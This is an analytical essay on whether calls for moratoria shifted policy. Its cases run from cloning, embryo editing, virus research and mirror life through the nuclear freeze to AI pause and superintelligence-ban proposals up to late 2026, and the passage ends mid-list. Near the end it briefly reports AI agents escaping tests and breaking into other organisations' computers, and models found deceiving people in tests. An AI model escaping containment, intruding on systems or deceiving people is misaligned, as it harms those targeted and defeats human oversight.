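By late 2003 UN diplomats were considering two drafts. Costa Rica and 44 other countries wanted to ban all human cloning. Belgium and 13 co-sponsors wanted to ban reproductive cloning and let each country choose between a ban, a moratorium and regulation for other kinds of human cloning, UN News (2003) reported. In November the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the decision for two years. Iran had proposed the delay on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, and Belgium supported it. So some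 supporters of the narrower treaty preferred no decision to the risk of losing to a total ban.

The Assembly put human cloning back on its agenda for 2004, but the committee gave up on a treaty and worked on a declaration instead. The Assembly adopted the declaration in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It asks states to ban all forms of human cloning insofar as they conflict with human dignity and the protection of human life. Governments can disagree about whether this wording covers research cloning, and South Africa's delegate said the ambiguity was deliberate. Germany and France had started the process together, but Germany voted for the declaration and France voted against it.

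In speeches that the United Nations recorded after the vote, each side blamed the other. Britain said the Assembly had failed to agree on a treaty because of the "intransigence" of countries that would not let others permit research cloning, and Singapore said the original initiative had been "hijacked". Costa Rica blamed a small group of states for rejecting any reference to human life.

### Britain's narrow law

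Britain outlawed reproductive cloning less than three weeks after the ProLife Alliance, which opposed all cloning, won a court case. The government had believed that its fertility regulator could prevent reproductive cloning by refusing to license it. The Alliance argued that Britain's 1990 fertility law covered only embryos created by fertilisation. The High Court agreed on 15 November 2001, which left cloning for both reproduction and research unregulated.

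The government rushed a bill through Parliament that made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. It became law on 4 December, according to the Department of Health's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 Explanatory Notes* (2001). The anti-abortion group LIFE demanded a ban on all cloning, and the ProLife Alliance called the bill "riddled with loopholes", Independent Catholic News reported. Some members of Parliament tried to block the bill with an amendment that the health minister, Hazel Blears, said would reopen the whole debate on research cloning. UK Parliament's *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill* records that they lost by 288 votes to 49. The House of Commons passed the bill unamended the same evening.

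The ProLife Alliance had helped to bring about a law it thought far too weak. Its lawsuit created an emergency, and the government already had a solution, having promised in August 2000 to write the ban into law. The contrast between the Alliance's demands and the narrow ban had little to do with the outcome. Parliament had voted by large majorities earlier in 2001 to allow embryo research for stem cells, so opponents of research cloning could not stop the narrow ban by voting against it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, later ruled that the 1990 law did cover cloned embryos, so researchers needed a licence after all.

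### Did the larger demand cost the smaller one?

Larry Goldstein, an American stem cell researcher, thought the larger demand had prevented agreement. "We end up with no ban, because the extremists refuse to compromise," he said, as quoted in The GW Hatchet's *U.N. takes on human cloning for third time* (2004).

The UN negotiations are the best evidence for his view. Delegates who disagreed about everything else wanted to stop reproductive cloning, and France and Germany had proposed only the part on which they expected agreement. This narrow treaty would probably have had a good chance without the demand for a total ban. Some campaigners for a total ban were pleased when it failed. C-Fam's *UN to Reach Final Decision on Human Cloning/Vote Expected Tomorrow* treated the outcome as a defeat for a French and German attempt to win approval for "human experimental cloning".

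In Congress, the best test is the June 2007 House vote on a ban on reproductive cloning, which failed even though no total ban was competing against it. The debate in the Congressional Record's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2007* (2007) shows why. Joseph Pitts, a Pennsylvania Republican, argued that the bill gave scientists "permission to clone" embryos and then required them to let every one die. Members who agreed with him opposed the narrow ban because they thought it was worse than no law, not because they were holding out for a total ban.

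Some members may have voted no for other reasons. The bill's sponsors had introduced it only the previous evening. It had no hearings, and the procedure they used allowed no amendments. Joe Barton, a Texas Republican who had voted for stem cell research, said that ordinary committee work could probably have produced a bill that both sides supported. He suspected that Democrats wanted political cover for a stem cell vote the next day. If five opponents had switched, the bill would have had a simple majority, but it needed two-thirds, and the White House opposed it.

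Goldstein's complaint also applies to his own side. The House twice passed a total ban, which Bush supported. It would have prohibited reproductive cloning too, but its opponents in the Senate were unwilling to give up research cloning in exchange. Both sides put their dispute over research cloning ahead of stopping reproductive cloning, which they all opposed.

The deadlock did less damage than it might have. The Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over human cloning, though some legal scholars doubted that it had any. By April 2006, thirteen states had outlawed reproductive cloning, and six of them had also outlawed research cloning. Nobody has proved that a cloned child exists. Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of a religious sect, claimed in December 2002 to have cloned a baby but never produced the genetic tests it had promised.

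### Editing embryos

By 2015 CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of changing DNA, had made it realistic to edit human embryos. If such an embryo became a child, the child could pass the changes on. Two groups of scientists published warnings in March of that year:

- Edward Lanphier, Fyodor Urnov and colleagues wanted researchers to stop editing human embryos, sperm and eggs altogether, even in the laboratory, and suggested a voluntary moratorium.
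- David Baltimore, Paul Berg, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues wanted to discourage any attempt to produce a child, but to let laboratory research continue.

Lanphier ran a company that used gene editing to treat patients' body cells, making changes that their descendants would not inherit. He and his co-authors feared that a scandal over edited babies would damage this work too. Baltimore and Berg had both signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA.

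An international summit in December 2015 concluded that it would be irresponsible to create an edited child until safety questions had been resolved and there was broad agreement in society, but it avoided the word "moratorium". This position was close to that of Baltimore's group. Lanphier's broader demand may have made it look moderate but did not create it, because Baltimore's group had worked out its approach at a meeting in January, before either article appeared.

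Also in December 2015, the US Congress effectively banned attempts to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though it had failed to pass a similar ban for cloning. It added a clause to a spending bill that stops the FDA from considering applications for such trials, which can't legally go ahead without the agency. Congress has to renew the clause each year. The clause doesn't restrict privately funded laboratory research, so it avoided the dispute that had blocked the cloning bills.

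In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A third edited child was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that he is now free and continues gene-editing research without support from the Chinese government.

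The organisers of a second summit, where He presented his work, condemned it but also said it was time to define a path towards clinical trials. Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and sixteen colleagues, including Berg, replied in March 2019 with a call for a global moratorium. It had unusually clear terms. Countries would voluntarily allow no edited pregnancies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it met three conditions:

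- It gave public notice and consulted other countries, perhaps for two years.
- It showed through an open assessment that the use was justified.
- It established that its own society broadly agreed.

Laboratory research and the treatment of body cells could continue. Doudna, who had not signed, wrote later that year that moratoria were no longer strong enough and that the field needed regulation.

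No international body adopted the scheme. A commission set up by the American academies and Britain's Royal Society concluded in 2020 that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could edit embryos reliably without unwanted changes. It then described how a country might permit the first uses, mainly for serious diseases caused by a single gene. The World Health Organization (WHO) published a governance framework in 2021 that included recommendations on registering research and reporting illegal work. Its director-general had come closer to endorsing a moratorium in 2019, when he asked regulators everywhere not to allow further clinical work until its implications had been properly considered.

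He Jiankui's experiment prompted most of this activity. WHO announced its expert committee in December 2018, three months before the moratorium call, and the academies were already planning their commission. The call may have made it harder to present trials as the obvious next step. At a third summit, in 2023, the organisers said that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time", which was less favourable than their language in 2018. But by then experiments had also shown that editing could seriously damage embryos' chromosomes.

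National law was already mostly consistent with the moratorium. Baylis and colleagues reported in 2020 that, of the 96 countries whose policies they found, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. They found no country that expressly allowed it.

The latest call came in May 2025, when three organisations from the gene-therapy industry and its scientific societies asked for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing after a conference of scientists, ethicists and religious leaders, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). The International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) gave three reasons: too little evidence of safety, few patients who would need it as other treatments improve, and no global agreement on the ethics. Fierce Biotech's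 *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing* presented the call as an extension of the moratorium proposed after He's experiment. It also continued an older argument, since Lanphier had chaired the Alliance when he made his appeal in 2015. These organisations represent companies that treat body cells, so they would lose little from a halt and might be spared a scandal.

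The call has no legal force, and some entrepreneurs are pursuing embryo editing despite it. Preventive, a company in San Francisco, announced in October 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether editing embryos could safely prevent inherited disease. It said it would not try to create a child unless research showed it was safe. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, has similar aims. In November the three organisations repeated their call, and ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) rejected claims that "the technology is ready".

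Smith and Hunt made the case for a moratorium again in August 2026, in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026). They argued against any use for at least ten years, but also asked for the moratorium to last until strong ethical, legal and global governance was in place. People can easily check whether ten years have passed, but they could argue for decades about whether governance is strong enough. The five-year moratorium that Lander and his colleagues suggested in 2019 would have ended in 2024 if countries had adopted it.

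### Pauses in virus research

In 2011 researchers in the Netherlands and Wisconsin announced that they had altered H5N1, a dangerous bird flu virus, so that it could spread between mammals. They wanted to understand how a pandemic might start. Critics feared that the virus might escape from a laboratory or help terrorists, and American and Dutch officials at first tried to limit publication.

In January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers announced a sixty-day pause in this kind of work, which they later extended indefinitely. They wanted time to explain the benefits and safety measures, and to let governments review their policies. In early 2013, the researchers ended the pause for countries that had approved guidelines. By then, as Herzog and Parson note, most countries had no specific rules, and the risk assessment that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wanted was unfinished. The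 virologist Simon Wain-Hobson complained that many flu scientists had spent the time on "an academic exercise of self-justification". The terms of the pause did not require anyone to answer the critics before work resumed.

In July 2014 the Cambridge Working Group, made up of scientists and public health experts, called for curtailing experiments that create potential pandemic viruses until someone had weighed the risks against the benefits. In October the White House stopped new federal funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and started such an assessment. The pause followed the group's demand, but that summer federal laboratories had also mishandled anthrax and bird flu and found forgotten vials of smallpox. These accidents could have prompted a pause on their own. The critics probably influenced its form, since they had asked for an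 assessment.

The pause affected 21 projects, though NIH made exceptions for ten. It ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review system. A panel of experts from several fields would examine proposals that might create or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen before the department decided whether to fund them. The pause appears to have led to milder, lasting rules, though in practice they covered very little research. The panel saw only projects that the funding agency referred to it, and by 2021 it had reviewed three.

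The COVID-19 pandemic revived the debate, because many politicians suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory in China. In 2023 Florida banned research that enhances potential pandemic pathogens. In May 2024 the White House published a broader federal policy, which gave universities and funders a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. He also ordered a pause in federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready, and an end to federal funding for such work in China and other countries with weak oversight.

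Officials missed the deadline for the new policy. NIH suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis, and researchers complained that they could not tell what the order covered. Reformers had spent years arguing for the broader review system, but the halt came before it had a chance to work. Suspicion about the origin of COVID-19 explains the order better than the scientists' calls of 2012 and 2014 do, but the 2017 system was weak, so its defenders had few successes to cite.

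### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have the reverse of both. Nobody can make one yet, and scientists who study this think it would take at least a decade.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by their shape, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror bacterium, and the organisms that normally eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. The scientists wanted funders to refuse any project to create one unless convincing evidence showed that the danger was not real. One of them, the chemist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

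Supporters of this halt had much less to give up than virologists would have had in a pause on virus research. No company sells mirror bacteria, and no patients are waiting for them. The scientists also exempted mirror molecules, which might make long-lasting drugs, so chemists who wanted to develop those drugs could support the proposal. Supporters of a narrow cloning ban had also tried to exempt research, but their opponents wanted to stop that research most of all.

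The warning quickly gained support. In 2025 scientists discussed it at conferences in Paris and Manchester, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Scientists now disagree about where research should stop on the way to a living cell. Some want to restrict the mirror version of the machinery cells use to build proteins, because it would remove a major obstacle to creating a mirror bacterium. Others want to build it because it could make those drugs much easier to produce.

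## What separates the calls that shifted policy from those that did not?

The table compares eleven calls for a halt on six conditions that might explain their different results. The entries for commercial stakes and foreign competition are rough judgements of the situation at the time of each call.

| Case | Demand | Result | Body able to say no | Triggering event | Experts divided? | Commercial stakes | Foreign competition | Stated end condition |
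|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Defer two types of experiment | Halt, then guidelines | NIH, through grants | None harmful | Little at first | Low | Low | Hazards assessed or contained |
| Cambridge, 1976 | Two-year halt | Shorter halt, then city rules | City council | Planned laboratory | Yes | Low | Low | A date, later permanent rules |
| GM crops in the EU, 1999 | Suspend approvals | De facto moratorium, then strict laws | Five governments with a blocking minority | Mad cow disease, unlabelled soya | Yes | High | High | Labelling and tracing laws |
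| Nanotechnology, 2002 | Halt commercial production | Refused; reviews, later EU rules | Regulators, with gaps in the law | False alarm in 2006 | Somewhat | Medium | Medium | Partly untestable |
| Geoengineering, 2010 | Halt, including experiments | Non-binding halt | Treaty members, without enforcement | Ocean fertilisation plans | Yes | Low | Low | Vague |
| SCoPEx, 2021 | Cancel a balloon flight | Flight cancelled | Launch company | The planned flight | Yes | Low | Low | None |
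| Gene drives, 2016–2018 | Halt development, later release | Case-by-case conditions | Treaty members, without enforcement | None | Yes | Low | Low | Varied |
| Human cloning in the US, 1998–2007 | Total or reproductive ban | No federal law | FDA, authority disputed | Dolly the sheep | Only over research | Medium | Some | None |
| Embryo editing, 2019 | Moratorium on edited pregnancies | No global moratorium | National regulators | Birth of edited twins | Over the need for a moratorium | Low | Low | Five years, then conditions |
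| Virus research, 2014 | Curtail risky experiments | Funding pause, then narrow review | Federal funders | Laboratory accidents | Yes | Low | Low | Risk assessment |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Create no mirror bacteria | Wide support, no law | Funders | None | Little | Low | Low | Convincing evidence of safety |

### Which conditions recur?

When an activity stopped, someone usually had the power to stop it before the campaign began. NIH could withhold grants, and five European governments had enough votes to block approvals. Campaigners against nanotechnology had no such ally, because a company could often sell a nano-sized version of an approved substance without asking anyone. But the power to refuse was not enough to stop an activity. American regulators could have demanded more evidence about GM foods and chose not to.

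In most cases where work stopped, no industry lost much. The exception is GM crops in Europe, where seed companies had a lot at stake but supermarkets had almost nothing to gain from selling the crops. High commercial stakes may therefore matter less when another industry benefits from caution.

A triggering event seems to help with timing, but a call can shift policy without one. Scientists paused recombinant DNA research before anyone had been harmed. Nor does a trigger guarantee a change in policy, since the cloning of Dolly the sheep led to years of debate in Congress but no law. Experts don't have to agree either. Virologists were bitterly divided when the White House paused their funding.

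Whether a halt has a clear end condition helps to explain what follows it. The EU's moratorium led to labelling laws because governments had made those laws a condition for lifting it. The halt on geoengineering has no such condition, and it has stayed in place for 16 years without leading to detailed rules.

These patterns are suggestive at best. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and eleven cases can cover at most eleven of them. Foreign competition was also low in most of the cases, so they provide little evidence about whether a call can succeed when governments fear falling behind a rival.

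### What makes a moratorium effective?

Herzog and Parson distinguish three types of moratorium and give different conditions for each. A moratorium meant to manage risk should cover the dangerous activity but allow the research needed to understand it. Its end condition should be strict enough that outsiders trust the decision to resume. Support from the people doing the work helps, though a funder or regulator can also impose a moratorium.

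The recombinant DNA moratorium met these conditions. Scientists could design safer laboratories without doing the suspended experiments, and the first guidelines were strict enough to be relaxed later. The flu researchers' voluntary pause of 2012 did not meet the condition of trust, because they could resume without satisfying their critics. Geoengineering is a harder case because some of its risks can only be studied outdoors. In 2013 Parson and David Keith, one of the scientists behind SCoPEx, proposed two size thresholds. Interventions above the upper threshold would be under a moratorium, and very small experiments below the lower one would be allowed. Decisions about the sizes in between would wait until researchers knew more. Herzog and Parson describe this proposal as one attempt to solve the problem.

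A bargaining moratorium has to be fair enough for every party to comply and long enough for them to reach an agreement. By that standard, the European halt on GM approvals worked reasonably well inside the EU, though exporting countries had no part in the bargain and challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization.

When opponents think an activity is wrong in itself, a moratorium may have no result that both sides would call effective. Herzog and Parson think it can still reduce violence or gain time, and they note that attacks on GM crops declined. A moratorium can also become a ban, as happened with the dumping of low-level radioactive waste at sea. Each side used ambiguous risk assessments to support its own position, and opponents eventually made dumping unattractive even to governments that had supported it.

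These conditions fit the adopted moratoria in the table fairly well, but they apply only once a moratorium exists. They cannot explain why Britain refused one on nanotechnology, or show whether the demand for one made milder rules more likely. The call to pause edited pregnancies had a fixed term, allowed research and set out how countries could proceed afterwards, yet no international body adopted it.

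### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign against nuclear weapons in the 1980s is a useful test because competition from abroad was so strong. In 1979 several peace groups were asking the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, urged them to demand the same of the Soviet Union. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying the weapons, as the historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. She argued that the two sides were roughly equal, so a freeze would preserve the balance and make reductions possible later.

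Activists put a nuclear freeze on local ballots in western Massachusetts that year, and it won in 59 of 62 towns. One organiser recalled in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* that they had called it a "moratorium" before deciding that "freeze" was a better term.

On 12 June 1982, nearly a million people demonstrated in New York in what was then the largest political rally in American history. That autumn, ten states voted on the nuclear freeze, and all but Arizona approved it. Together with the local ballots, these votes covered about a third of the American electorate. Polls in 1983 found that support averaged 72 percent.

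In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by 204 to 202. It passed one in May 1983, by 278 to 149, but an amendment would have ended the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a specified period. Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, writes that such amendments made the text muddled and contradictory, and that the non-binding resolution did nothing to restrain the nuclear build-up. Later in May 1983 the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate set the freeze aside in October.

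By then moderates had an alternative to the freeze. Senators William Cohen, a Republican, and Sam Nunn, a Democrat, proposed a "build-down", in which each country would retire two older warheads for every new one it deployed. The number of warheads would fall, but both countries could keep building better weapons, which the freeze was meant to prevent. Several members of Congress supported the MX missile in return for a more flexible American position on arms control. President Ronald Reagan added a version of the build-down to his negotiating proposals in October 1983, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

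The build-down, a milder measure, seems to have gained from the more radical demand for a freeze, since senators could support it in response to public anxiety without backing a freeze. But it also helped the White House get the MX missile, which the freeze movement opposed. The movement had a more direct success in December 1982, when Congress held up production money for the MX. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) called this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history. Congress eventually cut the planned number of missiles from 200 to 50, after a separate five-year campaign against the MX.

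Reagan tried to discredit the movement by claiming in November 1982 that "foreign agents" had helped to start it, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union controlled it. *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson, 2011) describes a subtler strategy, in which the White House used abortion and school prayer to try to separate religious supporters of the freeze from its secular organisers. In March 1983 Reagan offered a different hope of safety through the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles.

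### Did the freeze change Reagan?

Wittner thinks the movement changed Reagan's policy as well as his language. In April 1982, weeks after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that if "arms control remains an issue", he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Wittner adds that Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, had absorbed many of the Western peace movement's ideas.

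Peterson considers this too generous. Reagan had supported abolishing atomic weapons in 1945, and he believed that an American build-up would persuade the Soviet Union to negotiate deep cuts. On this account, the freeze was a problem for his electoral coalition but had lost its force before the 1984 election. Conservatives go further and credit the build-up with ending the Cold War, as The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War* explains.

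Cortright, an activist-scholar, takes a position closer to Wittner's in a review of Henry Maar's history of the movement. Cortright thinks the movement created the political climate for arms reductions and that Reagan adapted to it, partly by presenting himself as a peace candidate. Maar found memos in which Reagan's advisers worried about the freeze's grassroots strength.

The evidence that the nuclear freeze campaign changed the Reagan administration's rhetoric is good, because the timing fits and the White House was plainly worried. The evidence that it led to treaties is much weaker. Wittner himself notes in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration of Ronald Reagan* that European governments were already pressing Reagan to negotiate over medium-range missiles in early 1981. Agreement came only after Gorbachev took office, and the treaties of 1987 and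 1991 reduced arsenals without imposing the freeze that Forsberg had proposed.

The freeze fits the pattern in the table in one respect, because the movement did best where Congress could refuse to fund a particular missile. It also shows that a call for a halt can become popular despite rivalry with another country, if the halt would bind both. But Reagan disputed that the freeze was fair. He said the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would preserve its advantage, rejecting the assumption of equality on which Forsberg's bargain depended.

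### Can anyone put a number on influence?

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) estimated how much protests helped restrain several technologies. He defined influence as the probability of an outcome with the protests minus its probability without them. An estimate of 30 to 60 percent therefore means he thinks protests made the outcome 30 to 60 percentage points more likely.

| Outcome | Harrison's estimate of influence |
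|---|---|
| More ambitious British climate policies, 2019 | 40–70% |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx | 30–60% |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on GM crops | 30–50% |
| Reagan's move towards a "nuclear freeze" | 20–40% |
| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power | 10–30% |
| Cancellation of SPICE | 10–30% |
| National bans on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer | 5–25% |
| Later nuclear arms treaties | 5–15% |
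| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15% |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15% |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10% |

Harrison spent only about two to five hours on each case except GM crops, which he studied at greater length in *Go Mobilize*. He disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests and asked experts to correct his mistakes. For example, he dates the Saami Council's letter about SCoPEx to 2022, a year too late, even though his argument that the protesters had influence depends on timing.

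Such percentages make a judgement explicit. Readers can see that Harrison thinks protests mattered more to Reagan's position than to the treaties that followed, and they can disagree with a particular figure. But he did not calculate the ranges from a sample, so they are not statistical confidence intervals, and nobody can check them against what would have happened without the protests.

The same increase in probability can also imply very different chances that protests made the difference. Suppose protests raise the chance of a moratorium by 30 percentage points, from 5 to 35 percent, and never make one less likely. If a moratorium then happens, there is an 86 percent chance (30 in 35) that it would not have happened without them. If protests instead raise the chance from 65 to 95 percent, that figure is 32 percent (30 in 95). Harrison gives the difference but not the two probabilities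 behind it.

The outcome is also hard to define. Reagan never moved towards a freeze in Forsberg's sense, so the estimate of 20 to 40 percent must refer to his rhetoric or his willingness to negotiate. The figures also cover protests in general, including those that demanded reform, and do not measure whether asking for a halt made a milder rule easier to accept.

### The calls that nobody remembers

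Historians tend to write about calls that drew a response. Suppose campaigners made 100 calls for a halt, and stricter rules followed ten of them. If historians write about eight of those ten but only nine of the other 90, the success rate will appear to be 47 percent (eight of 17) when it is actually 10 percent. Harrison looked specifically for technologies that had been restrained and had faced protests, so his cases cannot show how often protests succeed.

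One call that changed little is well known because it came from Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In 2000 he argued in *Wired* that some new technologies were too dangerous to pursue. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, especially machines or organisms that could copy themselves. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

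People discussed the essay widely, but no government relinquished any of these fields. Three years later Congress authorised billions of dollars for nanotechnology research. Joy had named whole areas of science, which no single funder or regulator controlled, and he gave officials no specific experiment to stop. His essay may have encouraged debate about the ethics of nanotechnology, but it is hard to point to a rule that it changed.

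Herzog and Parson found that few of the eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering explained what a moratorium would achieve or how, and that together they had contributed little to the debate.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work on the years after 1944, when leaders seriously considered giving an international organisation control of dangerous nuclear activities. Such proposals would normally have sounded naive, and even then they did not become policy. The American version, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed partly because the Soviet Union thought it would preserve American dominance.

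Forgotten cases can also make restraint look rarer than it is. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has collected dozens of possible examples of technologies that governments or companies delayed or abandoned. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons, a Soviet computer network and a hydrogen bomb with about 670,000 times the power of the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Maas argues that people easily overlook technologies that were never built, or assume afterwards that they could never have worked.

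His survey lists candidates, and he warns that many need more research. The reasons for abandoning them include cost, rivalry between government departments and the belief that another technology would do the job better. Public pressure or fear of harm mattered in only a few cases. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons even after an attempt to ban them by treaty failed. A historian who knew only about the proposed ban might have credited it with the result, but governments abandoned many other weapons that nobody had campaigned against.

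## Have calls to pause or ban advanced AI moved the policy centre since 2023?

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and none of them did. By December 2026 two American legislators were proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, wanted limits on how far or how fast AI advances. As recently as January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had thought legislation should start with transparency.

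Mainstream proposals have become much stricter, at least among some companies and some Democrats in Congress, but binding rules have changed far less. Calls for a halt may have contributed to the stricter proposals. However, in July 2026 the public learned that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. Those incidents might have caused most of the change even if nobody had called for a halt.

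### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

| Date | Demand | What would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments" | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| October 2025 | Statement by scientists and technology leaders | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
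| March 2026 | Data-centre moratorium bill | Building and upgrading of AI data centres | Congress passes laws on safety, jobs and energy and expressly ends the halt |
| August 2026 | Letter from Senator Bernie Sanders to three chief executives | AI development | Not stated |
| September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI | Permanent for superintelligence; for the rest, until a new department has issued safety rules |
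| December 2026 | Sanders's Senate speech | The same | The same |

The 2023 letter set the clearest condition for ending a pause. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if AI companies did not quickly agree to pause. The companies kept training more powerful systems, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced an AI company four months later. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. A rejected call for a pause might lead to a milder measure like this, but ChatGPT had already put AI on ministers' agendas. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

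The 2025 statement, whose supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a "prohibition" on superintelligence. This was in effect a call for a moratorium, because the statement set conditions for lifting the prohibition. Nobody can say exactly when those conditions would be met, since scientists could disagree about whether they had reached a consensus.

Sanders, a Vermont independent who usually votes with the Democrats, was worrying mainly about jobs when he called for a slowdown in December 2025, according to Bowden, in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*. Three months later he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop work on any site that develops or runs AI at scale, and on any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. Before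 work could resume, Congress would have to pass laws that:

- made the government approve AI products before their release;
- protected workers from losing their jobs to AI and shared the industry's wealth with the public;
- kept new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and let local communities reject them.

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. A company could not meet these conditions by making its models safer, whereas the biologists of 1974 could end their own pause by designing better containment. The bill would also let companies train new models in their existing data centres.

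Sanders quoted both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement in the bill's findings to support a stop to data centres, though neither had asked for one. He also quoted Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had both said in 2026 that they would favour slowing down if others did too.

On 10 August Sanders wrote to Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asking them to pause development and warning that the Senate would act if they did not (Axios, *Sanders calls for AI development pause*, 2026). He announced the superintelligence ban on 3 September. Legislators in Britain also took up the subject in a bill of 8 September.

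### What the Sanders and Casar bill would stop

Sanders wrote the ban bill with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They introduced it in the Senate on 23 September and in the House a day later. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

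The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. Companies would also face a moratorium on training, modifying or fine-tuning advanced systems, and on deploying any they had not yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. An advanced system is generally one whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. GPT-4 probably took about twice that, so the moratorium would cover some systems that the pause proposed in the 2023 letter would not have covered. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year.

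The definition of superintelligence changed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. By 23 September the definition covered an AI that "exceeds" human abilities "across most domains", according to the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also covered any system able to disempower humanity.

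The change in wording affects how a ban might apply to current AI models. On 3 September OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. Under the first wording, that description would have been an argument for banning Astra. The second wording leaves more room for systems that equal people but do not surpass them.

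The bill would also prohibit what it calls superintelligence precursors. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Researchers have found existing models deceiving people in tests, so a strict reading of the deception clause could cover products now on sale. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution.

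Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The article described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Both versions went to committee, and neither has become law.

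### Pacing instead of a pause

Executives who reject a pause have begun to talk about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the advance of AI without stopping it. Staff at AI companies had already titled a July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing for slowing progress enough for safety work to keep up. Altman agreed in public, according to the news agency ANI.

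The second part of the essay, published on 30 November, proposes five principles for federal legislation. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) and the Greek technology site Infocom describe them:

1. Companies would assess the risks before they train a powerful model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it, and would report serious incidents publicly.
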